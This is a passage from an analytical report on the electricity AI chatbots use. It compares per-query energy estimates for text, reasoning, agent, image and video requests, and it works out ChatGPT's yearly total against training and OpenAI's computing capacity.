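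A slow reply also raises the estimate whatever the reason for it, even if the query was only waiting in a queue or sharing the chips with a larger batch. Several of the results look suspicious for this reason:

- Llama 3.1 70B comes out at 1.27 Wh for a short query and Llama 3.3 70B, a model of the same size, at 0.24 Wh.
- Llama 3.1 405B comes out at 2.2 Wh, about six times the 0.36 Wh that ML.ENERGY's measurement implies for a whole service.
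- DeepSeek-R1 comes out at 19.3 Wh on DeepSeek's own servers and 2.4 Wh on Microsoft's.

Nearly all of the eightfold difference between DeepSeek's servers and Microsoft's must come from DeepSeek's slower replies, because Jegham and colleagues assumed the same maximum power for both and a PUE of 1.27 for DeepSeek against 1.12 for Microsoft. They attribute the gap to less efficient hardware and data centres, but DeepSeek may have been slower because it was serving more people on each chip.

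The paper cites Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh, which is 19% below its own estimate of 0.42 Wh, as some support for that estimate. The support is modest because nobody outside OpenAI knows how Altman's figure was produced, or even whether it was measured, and because the paper's estimate would not have matched it with a batch size at either end of the paper's own range.

### Unrealistic tests

AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY have both measured the electricity used to run Llama 3.1 70B on H100 chips. AI Energy Score's average of 1.72 Wh per query is over forty times ML.ENERGY's median of 0.04 Wh. The main difference is that AI Energy Score ran one query at a time, without the software that companies use to serve many people at once. The choice of which equipment to count can't explain the gap, because both figures cover only the chips.

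Running every model alone on the same type of chip makes sense for giving star ratings, because it puts the models on an equal footing. But a chatbot company that worked this way would need far too many chips, so the result is a poor guide to ChatGPT's electricity use.

*Understanding Efficiency* found an even wider range for a single small model, Llama 3.1 8B. With 32-bit numbers and no batching, a request used 0.12 Wh of chip energy. With 16-bit numbers, proper serving software and requests arriving at regular intervals, it used 0.0011 Wh, less than a hundredth as much.

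Oviedo and colleagues conclude that estimates from unrealistic conditions are 4 to 20 times too high. They adjusted AI Energy Score's estimate of 1.72 Wh for 8-bit numbers, which lowered it to 1.01 Wh, and compared it with their own estimate of 0.09 Wh for the same model. They also compared their estimates with the IEA's, which were about 20 times as high for Mixtral 8x22B (about 1.25 Wh against 0.06 Wh) and just under four times as high for DeepSeek-R1 (2.25 Wh against 0.63 Wh).

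In each case they measured the error against their own simulation of fully loaded servers. Applying their factor of 1.31 for running a whole service, including quiet hours, would reduce the range to about 3 to 16. The low end also depends on their doubtful figure for DeepSeek-R1. Still, ML.ENERGY's measurements of the Llama models are lower than the simulated figures, so the claim that these tests greatly overstate energy use looks right.

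### Boundaries and real change

Differences in what is counted matter less. For example, Google's figure for its whole service is 1.7 times its figure for the active chips alone. Including the model's development might double the energy again, but Ostrovsky doesn't say how much of the 0.6 Wh is development. If answering the query took 0.3 Wh, as in Epoch AI's earlier estimate, development would account for the other half. However, the models changed between the two estimates, so this is only a rough guide.

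It is harder to tell how much the actual energy use per answer has changed since 2023. Epoch AI's comparison with de Vries allows for a roughly twofold reduction from newer chips and smaller models. Google, however, reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. That would put the median at about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above even de Vries's figure. If Google's early chatbot did use that much, the high estimates of the time were more reasonable than they now look, although de Vries reached his by assuming answers that were too long.

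### How far the recent figures agree

Six of the nine sources in the table give a figure between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. These figures describe different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Altman gave an average and Google a median. Oviedo and colleagues simulated open models, and Epoch AI assumed a longer answer than Jegham and colleagues did. For a 300-token answer, Epoch AI's method gives about 0.18 Wh, less than half the 0.42 Wh that Jegham and colleagues reported for the same model.

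CLEER, a newer project from the Sustainable AI Group, may narrow the range of estimates for closed models. The group ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models under realistic conditions and released the first results in September 2026. It estimates each closed model's energy use from that of the open models that perform most like it. Energy use for the same task varied more than 30-fold depending on the model, so the figure for a typical answer depends heavily on which model gives it.

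Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* can't serve as an independent check on Google's published figure, because its Gemini estimates start from that figure. Its results also depend on the settings. The default PUE is 1.45, which would overstate the total by about a third for a service in Google's data centres, where the average is 1.09.

The best evidence is still Google's metering and the measurements of open models on busy servers. Both suggest that an ordinary answer uses a few tenths of a watt-hour or less, so the 3 Wh figure is probably too high.

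### From a typical answer to an average one

In a *Washington Post* article about students' use of chatbots, Dunn and Zhao compared the energy used by a median query to one second of microwaving, and concluded that 100 questions use roughly as much as heating a burrito. Garland and Heneghan object that the total for 100 questions depends on the mean energy per question, not the median, and that one question can run the model several times.

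They simulated requests of six kinds, from general chat to hard problem-solving, and calculated the energy used on models of the largest current size. The median was 0.297 Wh and the mean was 0.797 Wh, 2.7 times as high. They chose the mix of tasks for illustration, and it contains more long documents and hard problems than most people's chats. For general chat alone, the mean was still higher than the median, at 0.261 Wh compared with 0.140 Wh.

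Oviedo and colleagues report a similar gap between their median of 0.31 Wh per query and their total for a billion ordinary queries, which works out to 0.73 Wh each. Running a whole service accounts for a factor of 1.31, and the remaining factor of 1.8 is the ratio of the mean to the median. An estimate of ChatGPT's total electricity use based on 0.3 Wh per query could therefore be too low by half or more, even if 0.3 Wh were right for a typical query.

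### One person's share

An average American household uses about 29,000 Wh of electricity a day, according to Ostrovsky. Its members would have to send over 400 chatbot messages a day, at 0.6 Wh each, to increase that by 1%, or 290 Wh. It would take about 1,200 messages at Google's figure of 0.24 Wh and 100 at de Vries's 2.9 Wh. Garland and Heneghan estimate that the average active ChatGPT user sent about 26 messages a week in 2025. At 0.6 Wh each, those messages use 16 Wh a week, less than the household uses in a minute.

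For someone who types ordinary questions, the disagreement between the estimates hardly matters, because even the highest figure amounts to a tiny share of household electricity use. It matters more for heavy tasks. Epoch AI estimates that a prompt with 100,000 tokens of documents uses almost 40 Wh, so about seven such prompts a day would add 1% to the household's electricity use.

The household comparison doesn't show whether the total is large, because one person's messages use the same small share of a household's electricity whether a thousand people use the chatbot or a billion.

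## Which requests use the most?

A small minority of requests can use most of a chatbot's electricity. Many of these produce answers thousands of tokens long because the model reasons at length or works as an agent. Others ask for a video or include a very long document.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them all to cover servers plus building overhead. For each of seven kinds of request, the table gives the median of the estimates that Bahi considered representative.

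| Request | Median | Range | Estimates used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 7 |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 Wh | 3 |
| Question about a document of about 10,000 tokens | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 Wh | 3 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | 10 |
| Prompt of about 100,000 tokens | 40 Wh | none given | 1 |
| One short video | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 Wh | 3 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 1 |

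Bahi's online calculator starts with an example day of 20 short answers, three reasoning answers, one long document, two images and one agent task. That day uses 176 Wh, and the agent task accounts for 85% of it. Without that task the total is about 26 Wh, and the three reasoning answers use twice as much as the 20 short ones.

### If one query in ten is long

Oviedo and colleagues simulated long queries in the same way as ordinary ones, but with a median answer of 5,000 tokens instead of 300. The median energy per query rose from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh, and a quarter of the long queries used more than 7 Wh. The researchers then calculated the electricity for a billion queries a day. If all of them are ordinary, the total is 0.73 GWh a day, including the extra 31% for running a whole service. If one in ten is long, it is about 1.7 GWh.

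In the second case, the 900 million ordinary queries use about 0.66 GWh, an average of 0.73 Wh each. The 100 million long queries use 1.04 GWh, about 60% of the total, an average of 10.4 Wh each. The totals for other mixes can be calculated from these averages.

| Long queries | Electricity for a billion queries | Share used by the long ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 GWh | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.83 GWh | 13% |
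| 1 in 20 | 1.2 GWh | 43% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.7 GWh | 61% |
| 1 in 5 | 2.7 GWh | 78% |

If one query in ten were long, the median query would use only slightly more energy, roughly 0.36 Wh instead of 0.31 Wh, because the query in the middle of the ranking would still be an ordinary one. Multiplying 0.36 Wh by a billion queries and adding 31% gives less than 0.5 GWh, under a third of the actual total.

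Even when every query is ordinary, the mean is about 0.56 Wh before the extra 31%, or 1.8 times the median. Much of that gap comes from the length of the answers. Oviedo and colleagues drew the lengths from an exponential distribution, in which most answers are short and a few are very long. Its mean is always 1.44 times its median, so a median of 300 tokens gives a mean of 433. The rest, a factor of about 1.25, presumably comes from differences between the three models they combined and from variation in server power.

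Oviedo and colleagues assumed that one query in ten is long so that long queries would produce roughly half of all tokens, as they do in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. At the study's answer lengths, however, that share would produce about 65% of the tokens. A share of about 6% would produce half, and would lower the total from 1.7 GWh to about 1.3. OpenRouter's requests also come largely from programmers and their software, so they are a poor guide to what people ask ChatGPT on their phones.

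Other assumptions make the energy estimate for each long query too low. The study's speed data stop at answers of about 4,000 tokens. Oviedo and colleagues assume that servers keep the same speed beyond that, although servers slow down as stored results accumulate. They also leave out the electricity that agents use to run tools and manage long prompts.

### Reasoning, documents and web pages

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, most of which the user never sees, before it answers. That extra text is why Zähl and colleagues' small model used seven times as much energy with reasoning switched on. Larger models can use several watt-hours per answer.

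Bahi's figure of 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer is less reliable than its ten estimates suggest. Nine of them come from Jegham and colleagues, who estimated energy use from response speed, so a slow service appears to use more energy even if it doesn't.

Measurements of open models are better evidence. According to figures Oviedo and colleagues compiled from ML.ENERGY, DeepSeek-R1 used a median of 7.45 Wh on B200 chips, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, used 3.32 Wh, with answers averaging 8,968 tokens. Both energy figures cover only the chips.

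Oviedo and colleagues multiplied these B200 figures by 2.8 to compare them with their own estimate of 10.6 Wh for DeepSeek-R1 on the older H100. This raised the R1 figure to 20.9 Wh. But the B200 is 2.8 times faster and also draws more power. Elsewhere in the study, they put the improvement in speed per watt at 1.5 to 2.5 times, which would give 11 to 19 Wh, closer to their estimate.

The evidence on long documents is mostly based on calculations. Bahi's figure of 40 Wh for a 100,000-token prompt comes only from Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o.

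A long conversation, like a long document, gives the model a lot of text to process. The model doesn't retain anything between messages, so the chatbot's software resends the earlier conversation with each new message. If each message has 100 tokens and each answer has 400, the model has received 23,500 tokens of prompts by the tenth message, although the user has typed only 1,000. By the twentieth message, the total is 97,000, so doubling the length of the conversation roughly quadruples the input.

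Companies avoid most of this work by reusing stored results. Retrieving these results still takes some energy, and nobody outside the companies knows how much. Starting a new chat for a new subject saves electricity either way.

Web search has a similar effect. The software adds text from web pages to the prompt, so even a one-line question becomes a longer prompt. If it adds 10,000 tokens, the best guide is Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 Wh for a prompt of that length, about eight times its figure for a short question. If it adds only a few short extracts, the answer should use far less. This is an inference from prompt length, not a measurement of web search. Bahi lists AI-written search answers as a task but gives no reference value for them.

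### Agents

An agent works in a loop. The model calls a tool, for example to open a web page or run a program, then uses the result to select the next step. Each step is a separate run of the model, and its prompt contains everything that has happened so far.

The most detailed figures come from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which saves exact token counts on the user's computer. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) analysed one developer's logs. The median session processed about 592,000 tokens over 24 requests to the model, only five of which were messages from the user.

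Anthropic publishes no energy figures for these tokens, so Couch derived them from Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a query with 100,000 tokens of input and about 530 of output. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input, and Couch assumed that energy follows the same ratio:

**40 Wh ÷ (100,000 + 5 × 530) tokens = about 390 Wh per million input tokens**

Output then uses 1,950 Wh per million tokens. Stored text that the model rereads uses 39 Wh per million tokens, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for it. At these rates, the median session used 41 Wh, and the median working day, with two or three agents running at once, used 1,300 Wh.

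Couch calls this "napkin math", and prices are an odd way to measure electricity because they also reflect business strategy. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Starting from Epoch AI's figure for a 10,000-token prompt would have given rates about half as high, and a session of about 21 Wh. As a check, Couch multiplied the energy per dollar of use by Anthropic's yearly revenue and got about 85 megawatts of power for answering queries. An Epoch AI researcher had estimated more than 80 megawatts, so the rates are at least plausible.

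The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reports in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026) that 1,138 prompts over eight weeks led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. His best estimate is about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. The model wrote only 0.4% of the tokens. About 96% were stored text that the agent reread at each step, and most of the uncertainty comes from how much energy that takes. Hausfather assumed that rereading stored text takes 10% of the energy of reading fresh input, and tested values from 1% to 25%.

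Hausfather's median session used around 600 Wh, about 15 times as much as Couch's. Their estimates of energy per token are fairly close, at about 53 and 69 Wh per million tokens, partly because their methods overlap. Hausfather's sessions used more energy because the agents processed far more tokens, around ten million in a typical session. Unlike a chat answer, an agent task has no typical size.

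Both men use these tools far more heavily than most people. A consumer agent that compares a few products or books a table has less to do. Suppose it calls the model ten times, each time rereading 30,000 tokens of stored text, taking in 2,000 new tokens from a web page and writing 300. The task would use about 25 Wh at Couch's rates, or 13 Wh at the lower rates, which is as much electricity as 40 to 80 ordinary answers.

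The Climate Brink also cites a 2026 paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, which gives 50 to 500 Wh for a task with 5 to 50 calls to a leading model. That is about 10 Wh per call, compared with 1.3 to 2.5 Wh in the invented example. The gap is plausible if the calls in the paper carry far more text. Hausfather's calls, for example, averaged about 230,000 tokens each. According to Bahi, no company has published measurements for its own closed agents, so consumer agents could fall anywhere in this range.

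### Images, video and voice

Aczel and colleagues at the United Nations University estimate that a typical chatbot query uses about 200 times as much energy as classifying a piece of text, such as labeling it "spam", and that generating a typical image uses about 1,450 times as much. The press release for their report, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), repeats both ratios.

*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) measured 88 open models on ten tasks, running one request at a time on Nvidia A100 chips. Generating a thousand images used an average of 2.907 kWh, and classifying a thousand texts used 0.002 kWh, so generating an image used about 1,450 times as much energy as classifying a text.

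The ratio is imprecise because the classification figure has only one significant digit, so rounding alone would allow anything from about 1,200 to 1,900. A few energy-intensive models also raised the average for images. The median image model used 1.35 kWh per thousand images and the median classifier 0.0023 kWh, a ratio of about 590.

Aczel and colleagues say that generating an image uses about 60 times as much energy as a short text answer, but the text models in the 2023 tests wrote only ten tokens, or about seven words. An image that takes 2.9 Wh uses about ten times as much energy as an ordinary chatbot answer, which takes 0.3 Wh. An image from the median model uses four or five times as much as the chatbot answer.

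Aczel and colleagues do not show how they got the ratio of 200 for chat. It is close to 0.42 Wh, Jegham and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o, divided by the 0.002 Wh for a classification. If so, the ratio compares a 2025 estimate for a large model on a shared server with a 2023 measurement of small models running alone. It still shows that using a large chatbot to filter spam is wasteful, but the exact number means little.

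Newer figures for images vary as much as the older ones. Bahi's median of 1.2 Wh combines the 2023 measurements with tests that *MIT Technology Review* published in 2025. Aczel and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which heavier image models used 30 to 45 times as much energy as efficient ones. An image from an efficient model could use less electricity than a paragraph of text.

Video needs much more energy. Most video models start from random noise and refine it into a clip in a series of steps. At each step, the model compares every small patch of every frame with all the others, so doubling the number of patches quadruples the number of comparisons. In *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) tested a small open model on an H100 chip and found that its energy use rose in proportion to the number of steps and with the square of both the resolution and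 the length of the clip.

Aczel and colleagues calculate that halving the number of frames in a video cuts the energy to about a quarter. Halving both the width and the height cuts it to about a sixteenth, because it leaves a quarter as many patches. The rule explains why the figures they report range from 0.14 Wh for a very short, low-resolution clip to over 400 Wh for a long, sharp one from a large model.

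Bahi's figure of 124 Wh for a short video is a rough estimate. It is the middle of three estimates that range from 4.3 to 944 Wh, and the median of all nine video estimates in the database is 29 Wh. All nine are for open models. Commercial services may be more efficient, but some also generate sound, and Delavande and colleagues point out that nobody has studied how much energy that adds.

If videos became common, they could easily use more electricity than text. Aczel and colleagues imagine a near future with 25 million clips a day at 90 Wh each. That is one clip for every hundred of the 2.5 billion prompts they attribute to ChatGPT, but the clips would use twice as much electricity as all the prompts combined. The number of clips is a guess, but even half as many would use about as much electricity as the prompts.

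Bahi's database has no entry for voice. A spoken conversation needs as much electricity as the same conversation in writing, plus some for turning speech into text and text into speech. Spoken answers are usually short, since few people want to listen to a 400-word reply, so the extra processing may use less electricity than it seems, though this is a guess because no one has measured it.

### How defaults decide the mix

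Few people choose how much computing their question gets. According to the UNRIC press release, most such decisions are made "by product defaults the user never sees". The company decides which model receives the question, whether that model reasons before answering, and how long its answers are.

Many services now make that last choice automatically. Software called a router sends simple messages to a small model or a quick mode, and hard ones to a large model or a reasoning mode. Oviedo and colleagues name GPT-5 as an example, and Microsoft offers business customers a similar router. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that letting a model switch its reasoning off can cut the energy per query to a fifth or less. They also cite research in which a router kept 97% of answer quality at a quarter to a half of the cost.

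Routing can also increase the total. Someone who never changes a fixed default model may get only quick answers, while a router may send some of the same questions to a reasoning model. In the billion-query table, raising the share of long queries from one in 20 to one in ten adds 40% to the electricity. The effect of routing depends on which models people would have used without it. The quoted savings don't account for this because they are measured against a service that sends every query to the expensive model.

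Switching reasoning on for everyone is the text default that uses the most energy, because the model then reasons through questions that don't need it. Limiting free users to a few reasoning answers or videos a day reduces the number of heavy requests, even if the company's motive is to save money. Shorter ordinary answers also use less energy. Aczel and colleagues calculate that a concise mode that shortened answers by 30% would save about a quarter of the energy per query, although both percentages are assumptions.

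Search engines also write AI answers that users didn't ask for. Aczel and colleagues calculate that if all five trillion web searches a year used 3 Wh each, they would need 15 TWh, compared with 1.5 TWh for conventional searches at Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh. But 3 Wh is high for a short summary. The same report gives 0.05 to 0.3 Wh for ordinary text answers from a language model. At the top of that range, AI answers would add 1.5 TWh to the energy used by conventional searches, instead of 13.5 TWh. A search engine can also store its answer to a common question and show it to thousands of people, which a chatbot can rarely do with a personal conversation.

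The real mix of requests is mostly unknown. Aczel and colleagues say that people mainly use ChatGPT for practical guidance, finding information and writing. These categories don't show how much computing a request takes, because a request for practical guidance can lead to a 100-word reply or to several minutes of reasoning and web searches. The Climate Brink cites an Anthropic finding that 97% of the use of its programming interface follows automated patterns typical of agents, but that interface serves developers and their software, not people chatting in an app.

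Without query lengths from Google or OpenAI, an outsider can't tell whether long queries make up 1% or 20% of a chatbot's traffic. The same number of queries would use about three times as much electricity at 20% as at 1%.

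## How much do all the answers add up to?

At the rate people were using ChatGPT in mid-2025, answering their messages took somewhere between 0.2 and 1.6 TWh of electricity a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from the energy per query. OpenAI has published the number of messages, but not recently.

### How many messages people send

By July 2025, over 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week and sending it more than 2.5 billion messages a day, about 29,000 a second. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* takes these figures from a study by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. About 330 million of the daily messages came from the United States, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*.

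Samaa TV reported that OpenAI announced a higher figure in August 2025, more than three billion a day. That count includes ChatGPT's business and school versions, while the study covered only consumer plans.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have given a daily total since then, so a newer estimate has to start from the number of users. TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October and 900 million in February 2026. OpenAI's products reached more than a billion people a week by September 2026, according to *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) by Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief. CTV News pointed out that the billion users OpenAI first announced in July included users of its coding agent, Codex, and its workplace product, ChatGPT Work.

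If a billion weekly users each send as many messages as users did in August 2025, the total is about 4.3 billion a day. Scaling up the consumer-only count instead gives 3.6 billion. People may well send more now. In a sample of accounts opened since October 2025, people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Raising the 4.3 billion estimate by the full 50% gives 6.4 billion a day, which is probably too high, because many of the people using ChatGPT in August 2025 had already been using it for months, and newcomers keep pulling the average down.

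Google publishes even less about the volume of use. The Gemini app had over 900 million monthly users in May 2026, up from 400 million a year earlier, and daily requests grew more than sevenfold over the same year (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). Requests per monthly user therefore roughly tripled. By July the app had 950 million monthly users, and daily users had tripled in a year (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Neither speech gives the number of requests, so nobody outside Google can calculate the app's total energy use. At Google's 2025 median of 0.24 Wh per request, each billion requests a day would use 88 GWh a year.

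Gemini's 950 million users are counted monthly, while ChatGPT's billion are counted weekly. A monthly count also includes people who open the app once and don't return, so the two figures represent very different amounts of use.

Google Search brings AI answers to even more people. According to Pichai, AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, and AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot, had over a billion. Google doesn't say how many searches get an AI answer. If every search did, the answers would use 0.25 to 1.5 TWh a year, based on Aczel and colleagues' range for ordinary text answers.

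### ChatGPT's yearly total

People send ChatGPT 2.5 billion queries a day, or about 912 billion a year. The table shows that yearly number, and the rough estimate for mid-2026, multiplied by four different averages for the energy per query.

| Energy per query | Where the figure comes from | 2.5 billion a day (July 2025) | 4.3 billion a day (estimate for mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 Wh | Google's median for Gemini | 220 GWh | 380 GWh |
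| 0.42 Wh | Jegham and colleagues' estimate for a short GPT-4o query | 383 GWh | 660 GWh |
| 0.73 Wh | Oviedo and colleagues' mean for ordinary queries | 670 GWh | 1,150 GWh |
| 1.7 Wh | The same study, with one query in ten long | 1,550 GWh | 2,670 GWh |

The best-known of these totals is 383 GWh, from Aczel and colleagues. It is based on 0.42 Wh per prompt, which they call "conservative". That is higher than OpenAI's and Google's own per-prompt figures, but it describes a short question. Because the total should also include heavy queries, 383 GWh is more likely to be too low than too high.

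The 220 GWh figure is close to a minimum because it applies the energy use of Google's median query to every query. The 1,550 GWh figure depends on an assumed share of long queries that no company has confirmed. For 2026, the true number is probably around 1 to 3 TWh, in the lower half of the right-hand column, unless efficiency has improved much since the per-query estimates were made.

About 36,000 American households use 383 GWh of electricity in a year, and about 250,000 use 2,670 GWh. The mix of queries affects the total more than the exact number of messages does. Going from 3.6 to 6.4 billion messages a day multiplies the total by 1.8, while going from the top row of the table to the bottom one multiplies it by seven.

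ChatGPT had about 50 million weekly users in 2023, according to Ostrovsky. If the number of users changed linearly between published counts and each user sent 26 messages per week throughout, the total from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to November 2026 would be about 2.5 trillion messages. Those messages would have used about 1 TWh of electricity at 0.42 Wh each, or 1.8 TWh at 0.73 Wh.

About half of those messages date from the last 12 months. The early years hardly add to the total, even if each answer used far more electricity then. At 2.9 Wh each, the high estimate from 2023, all the messages up to the end of that year would add only about 0.2 TWh.

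### Does answering use more electricity than training?

Aczel and colleagues put inference at 80–90% of AI's total energy use, and UNRIC, a UN information office, calls the usual focus on training outdated. The report by Aczel and colleagues cites Jegham and colleagues for this share, but that study estimated the energy used by single queries and did not measure how companies divide their computing between development and use.

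There is some evidence on how computing is divided between training and inference, mostly from what companies spend on it. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a 2022 article from Facebook that attributes 10% of power to experiments, 20% to training and 70% to inference. Those figures cover many kinds of AI, including the systems that choose what people see in their feeds. Inference has a much smaller share at the companies that make the leading chatbots.

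| Company and year | Development | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, published 2022 | 30% of power | 70% of power | 70% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4 billion | $1.8 billion | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | 40–50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |

The 2024 figures for OpenAI and the figures for Anthropic come from press reports that Epoch AI collected. The OpenAI figures include $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, although OpenAI spread the research cost over several years. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's computing roughly evenly between development and inference, while another Epoch AI analysis uses 40% for inference.

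OpenAI's accounts support the same conclusion. According to TechSpot, the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, while its cost of revenue, which includes much of the cost of running the models, was $7.5 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable because research and development includes salaries. But $10.59 billion of the research and development spending went to Microsoft, which rents computing to OpenAI, and that alone is more than the entire cost of revenue.

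Shares of spending may not match shares of electricity, because companies mostly rent chips by the hour, and a chip that sits idle while a researcher fixes a bug costs as much as a busy one but draws less power. If OpenAI splits its spending evenly between research and inference, inference would reach 80% of the electricity only if each dollar spent on it used four times as much electricity as a dollar spent on research. According to the figures Oviedo and colleagues used, a typical eight-chip server draws about 7.1 kW when busy and about 2.7 kW when idle. So even if the research servers sat idle all year, inference would use only about 73% of the electricity.

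The claim is a little more plausible for AI as a whole, because many companies run models trained by others. But Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five largest developers account for roughly 40% of the world's AI computing. If they spend half of that on development, inference can reach 80% of the total only if nobody else trains anything. This is not a strict limit, because the split between development and inference at Google, Meta and xAI is unknown. Still, an inference share of 80–90% looks too high for 2025, and it is clearly wrong for OpenAI and Anthropic.

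The word "training" causes some of the confusion, because people often compare inference with only the final training run, which is a small part of development.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how little of a company's spending on computing for research and development goes to final training runs. They used the number of calculations in each run to work out how many chip-hours it needed, then multiplied by the rental price. They compared the result with the company's total, which two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

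Final runs accounted for 22.6% of development spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Development as a whole therefore cost about four to ten times as much as the final runs. The margins of error are wide, and experiments probably use less electricity per dollar than a final run because they involve more failed jobs and waiting. But that is unlikely to cancel out even a fourfold gap.

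### How many days of answers equal one training run

Estimates of the electricity used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, differ by up to about tenfold. Rottenberg and colleagues cite 7.2 GWh, and Aczel and colleagues give 50 to 70 GWh over 100 days. OpenAI has not confirmed either figure.

The higher estimate implies a steady draw of 21 to 29 megawatts. The lower one implies 3 megawatts if the run took 100 days. That is only about twice the 1.6 megawatts that GPT-3's training needed, based on figures in the same UN University report. GPT-4 may have ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, so the higher estimate is easier to believe, although newer chips would have offset some of the extra power demand.

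Rottenberg and colleagues compare the lower estimate with 2.5 billion queries a day at 0.3 Wh each. Those queries use 0.75 GWh a day, so about ten days of answers use as much energy as the training run. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. The last two rows multiply the final run's energy by ten to account for all of development, using the ratio Denain and Wu found for OpenAI.

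| What is compared | Electricity | Days at 0.3 Wh per query | Days at 0.73 Wh | Days at 1.7 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, low estimate | 7.2 GWh | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Final run, high estimate | 70 GWh | 93 | 38 | 16 |
| All development, low estimate | 72 GWh | 96 | 39 | 17 |
| All development, high estimate | 700 GWh | 933 | 384 | 165 |

Depending on the numbers chosen, ChatGPT takes anywhere from two days to two and a half years to use as much electricity answering users as was used to train it. The claim that this takes days or weeks is probably right for the final training run at 2025 traffic, but it can easily be wrong for development as a whole, particularly because a company replaces its main model every year or so.

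These comparisons also set a model from early 2023 against traffic from mid-2025. If ChatGPT had 50 million weekly users in 2023, each sending 26 messages a week, it would have handled about 180 million queries a day. At 0.3 Wh each, those queries would have taken more than four months to use as much energy as the low estimate for GPT-4's final training run, and about three and a half years to match the high estimate. If each query used 2.9 Wh at the time, it would have taken two weeks to match the low estimate and about four months to match the high one.

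### A check against OpenAI's own capacity

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing capacity in units of power. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. These are year-end figures, so if capacity grew steadily, it averaged about 1.25 gigawatts over 2025. That much capacity would use about 11 TWh if it ran at full power all year.

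Suppose half of the 11 TWh went to inference, in line with Epoch AI's estimate. Then:

**5.5 TWh ÷ 912 billion queries = about 6 Wh per query**

This is a generous upper limit on the average. If the servers drew 70% of their maximum power, the limit would fall to about 4.2 Wh. Some of that electricity also goes to Codex, image and video generation, and developers who pay to use OpenAI's models in their own products, so the average ChatGPT message must use even less.

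The ceiling is compatible with every row in the table of yearly totals. It also allows an average of 2.9 Wh, although measurements of open models make that unlikely for ordinary text. It rules out an underestimate of twentyfold or more in the official figures.

The same calculation puts development at up to 5.5 TWh in 2025, or nearly 4 TWh at typical power. That is more than 50 times the highest estimate for training GPT-4 and at least twice the highest estimate here for a year of ChatGPT's answers at mid-2025 volume.

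OpenAI's capacity has also grown faster than its number of users. At the end of 2024, it had 1.5 watts for each of the 400 million people who used ChatGPT weekly two months later. A year later, it had 2.1 watts for each of 900 million weekly users. Over a week, 2.1 watts comes to about 355 Wh, while 26 messages use 11 Wh at 0.42 Wh each, or 44 Wh at 1.7 Wh each. Most of OpenAI's electricity must therefore go to something other than ordinary messages.

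### Where the rest of AI's electricity goes

The gap is far wider worldwide. AI computing used tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, according to Ostrovsky. Twenty gigawatts for a year is 175 TWh, and the mid-2026 estimates for ChatGPT are 0.2 to 1.5% of that. For 2025, Aczel and colleagues cite an estimate of 93 TWh for AI, or a steady 10.6 gigawatts. The two figures are consistent, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

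Two facts mostly explain why a product with a billion users accounts for so little. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025, and only about half of that share went to inference.

| | Share of AI computing | Electricity, if the total is 175 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| All AI computing | 100% | 175 TWh |
| OpenAI | 10–15% | 18–26 TWh |
| OpenAI's inference | 5–7.5% | 9–13 TWh |
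| ChatGPT's answers, from the per-query figures | 0.2–1.5% | 0.4–2.7 TWh |

The table applies shares of computing power from the end of 2025 to electricity use in mid-2026, so it is only a rough guide. But it shows that ChatGPT could hardly use more than about 7% of AI's electricity, even if the per-query figures were badly wrong. For ChatGPT to use all 175 TWh, each message would have to take about 110 Wh, nearly as much as generating a short video.

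Research and training account for the largest identifiable part of the rest. If the five biggest developers have about 40% of the world's AI computing and use half of it for development, their development work alone uses 35 of the 175 TWh.

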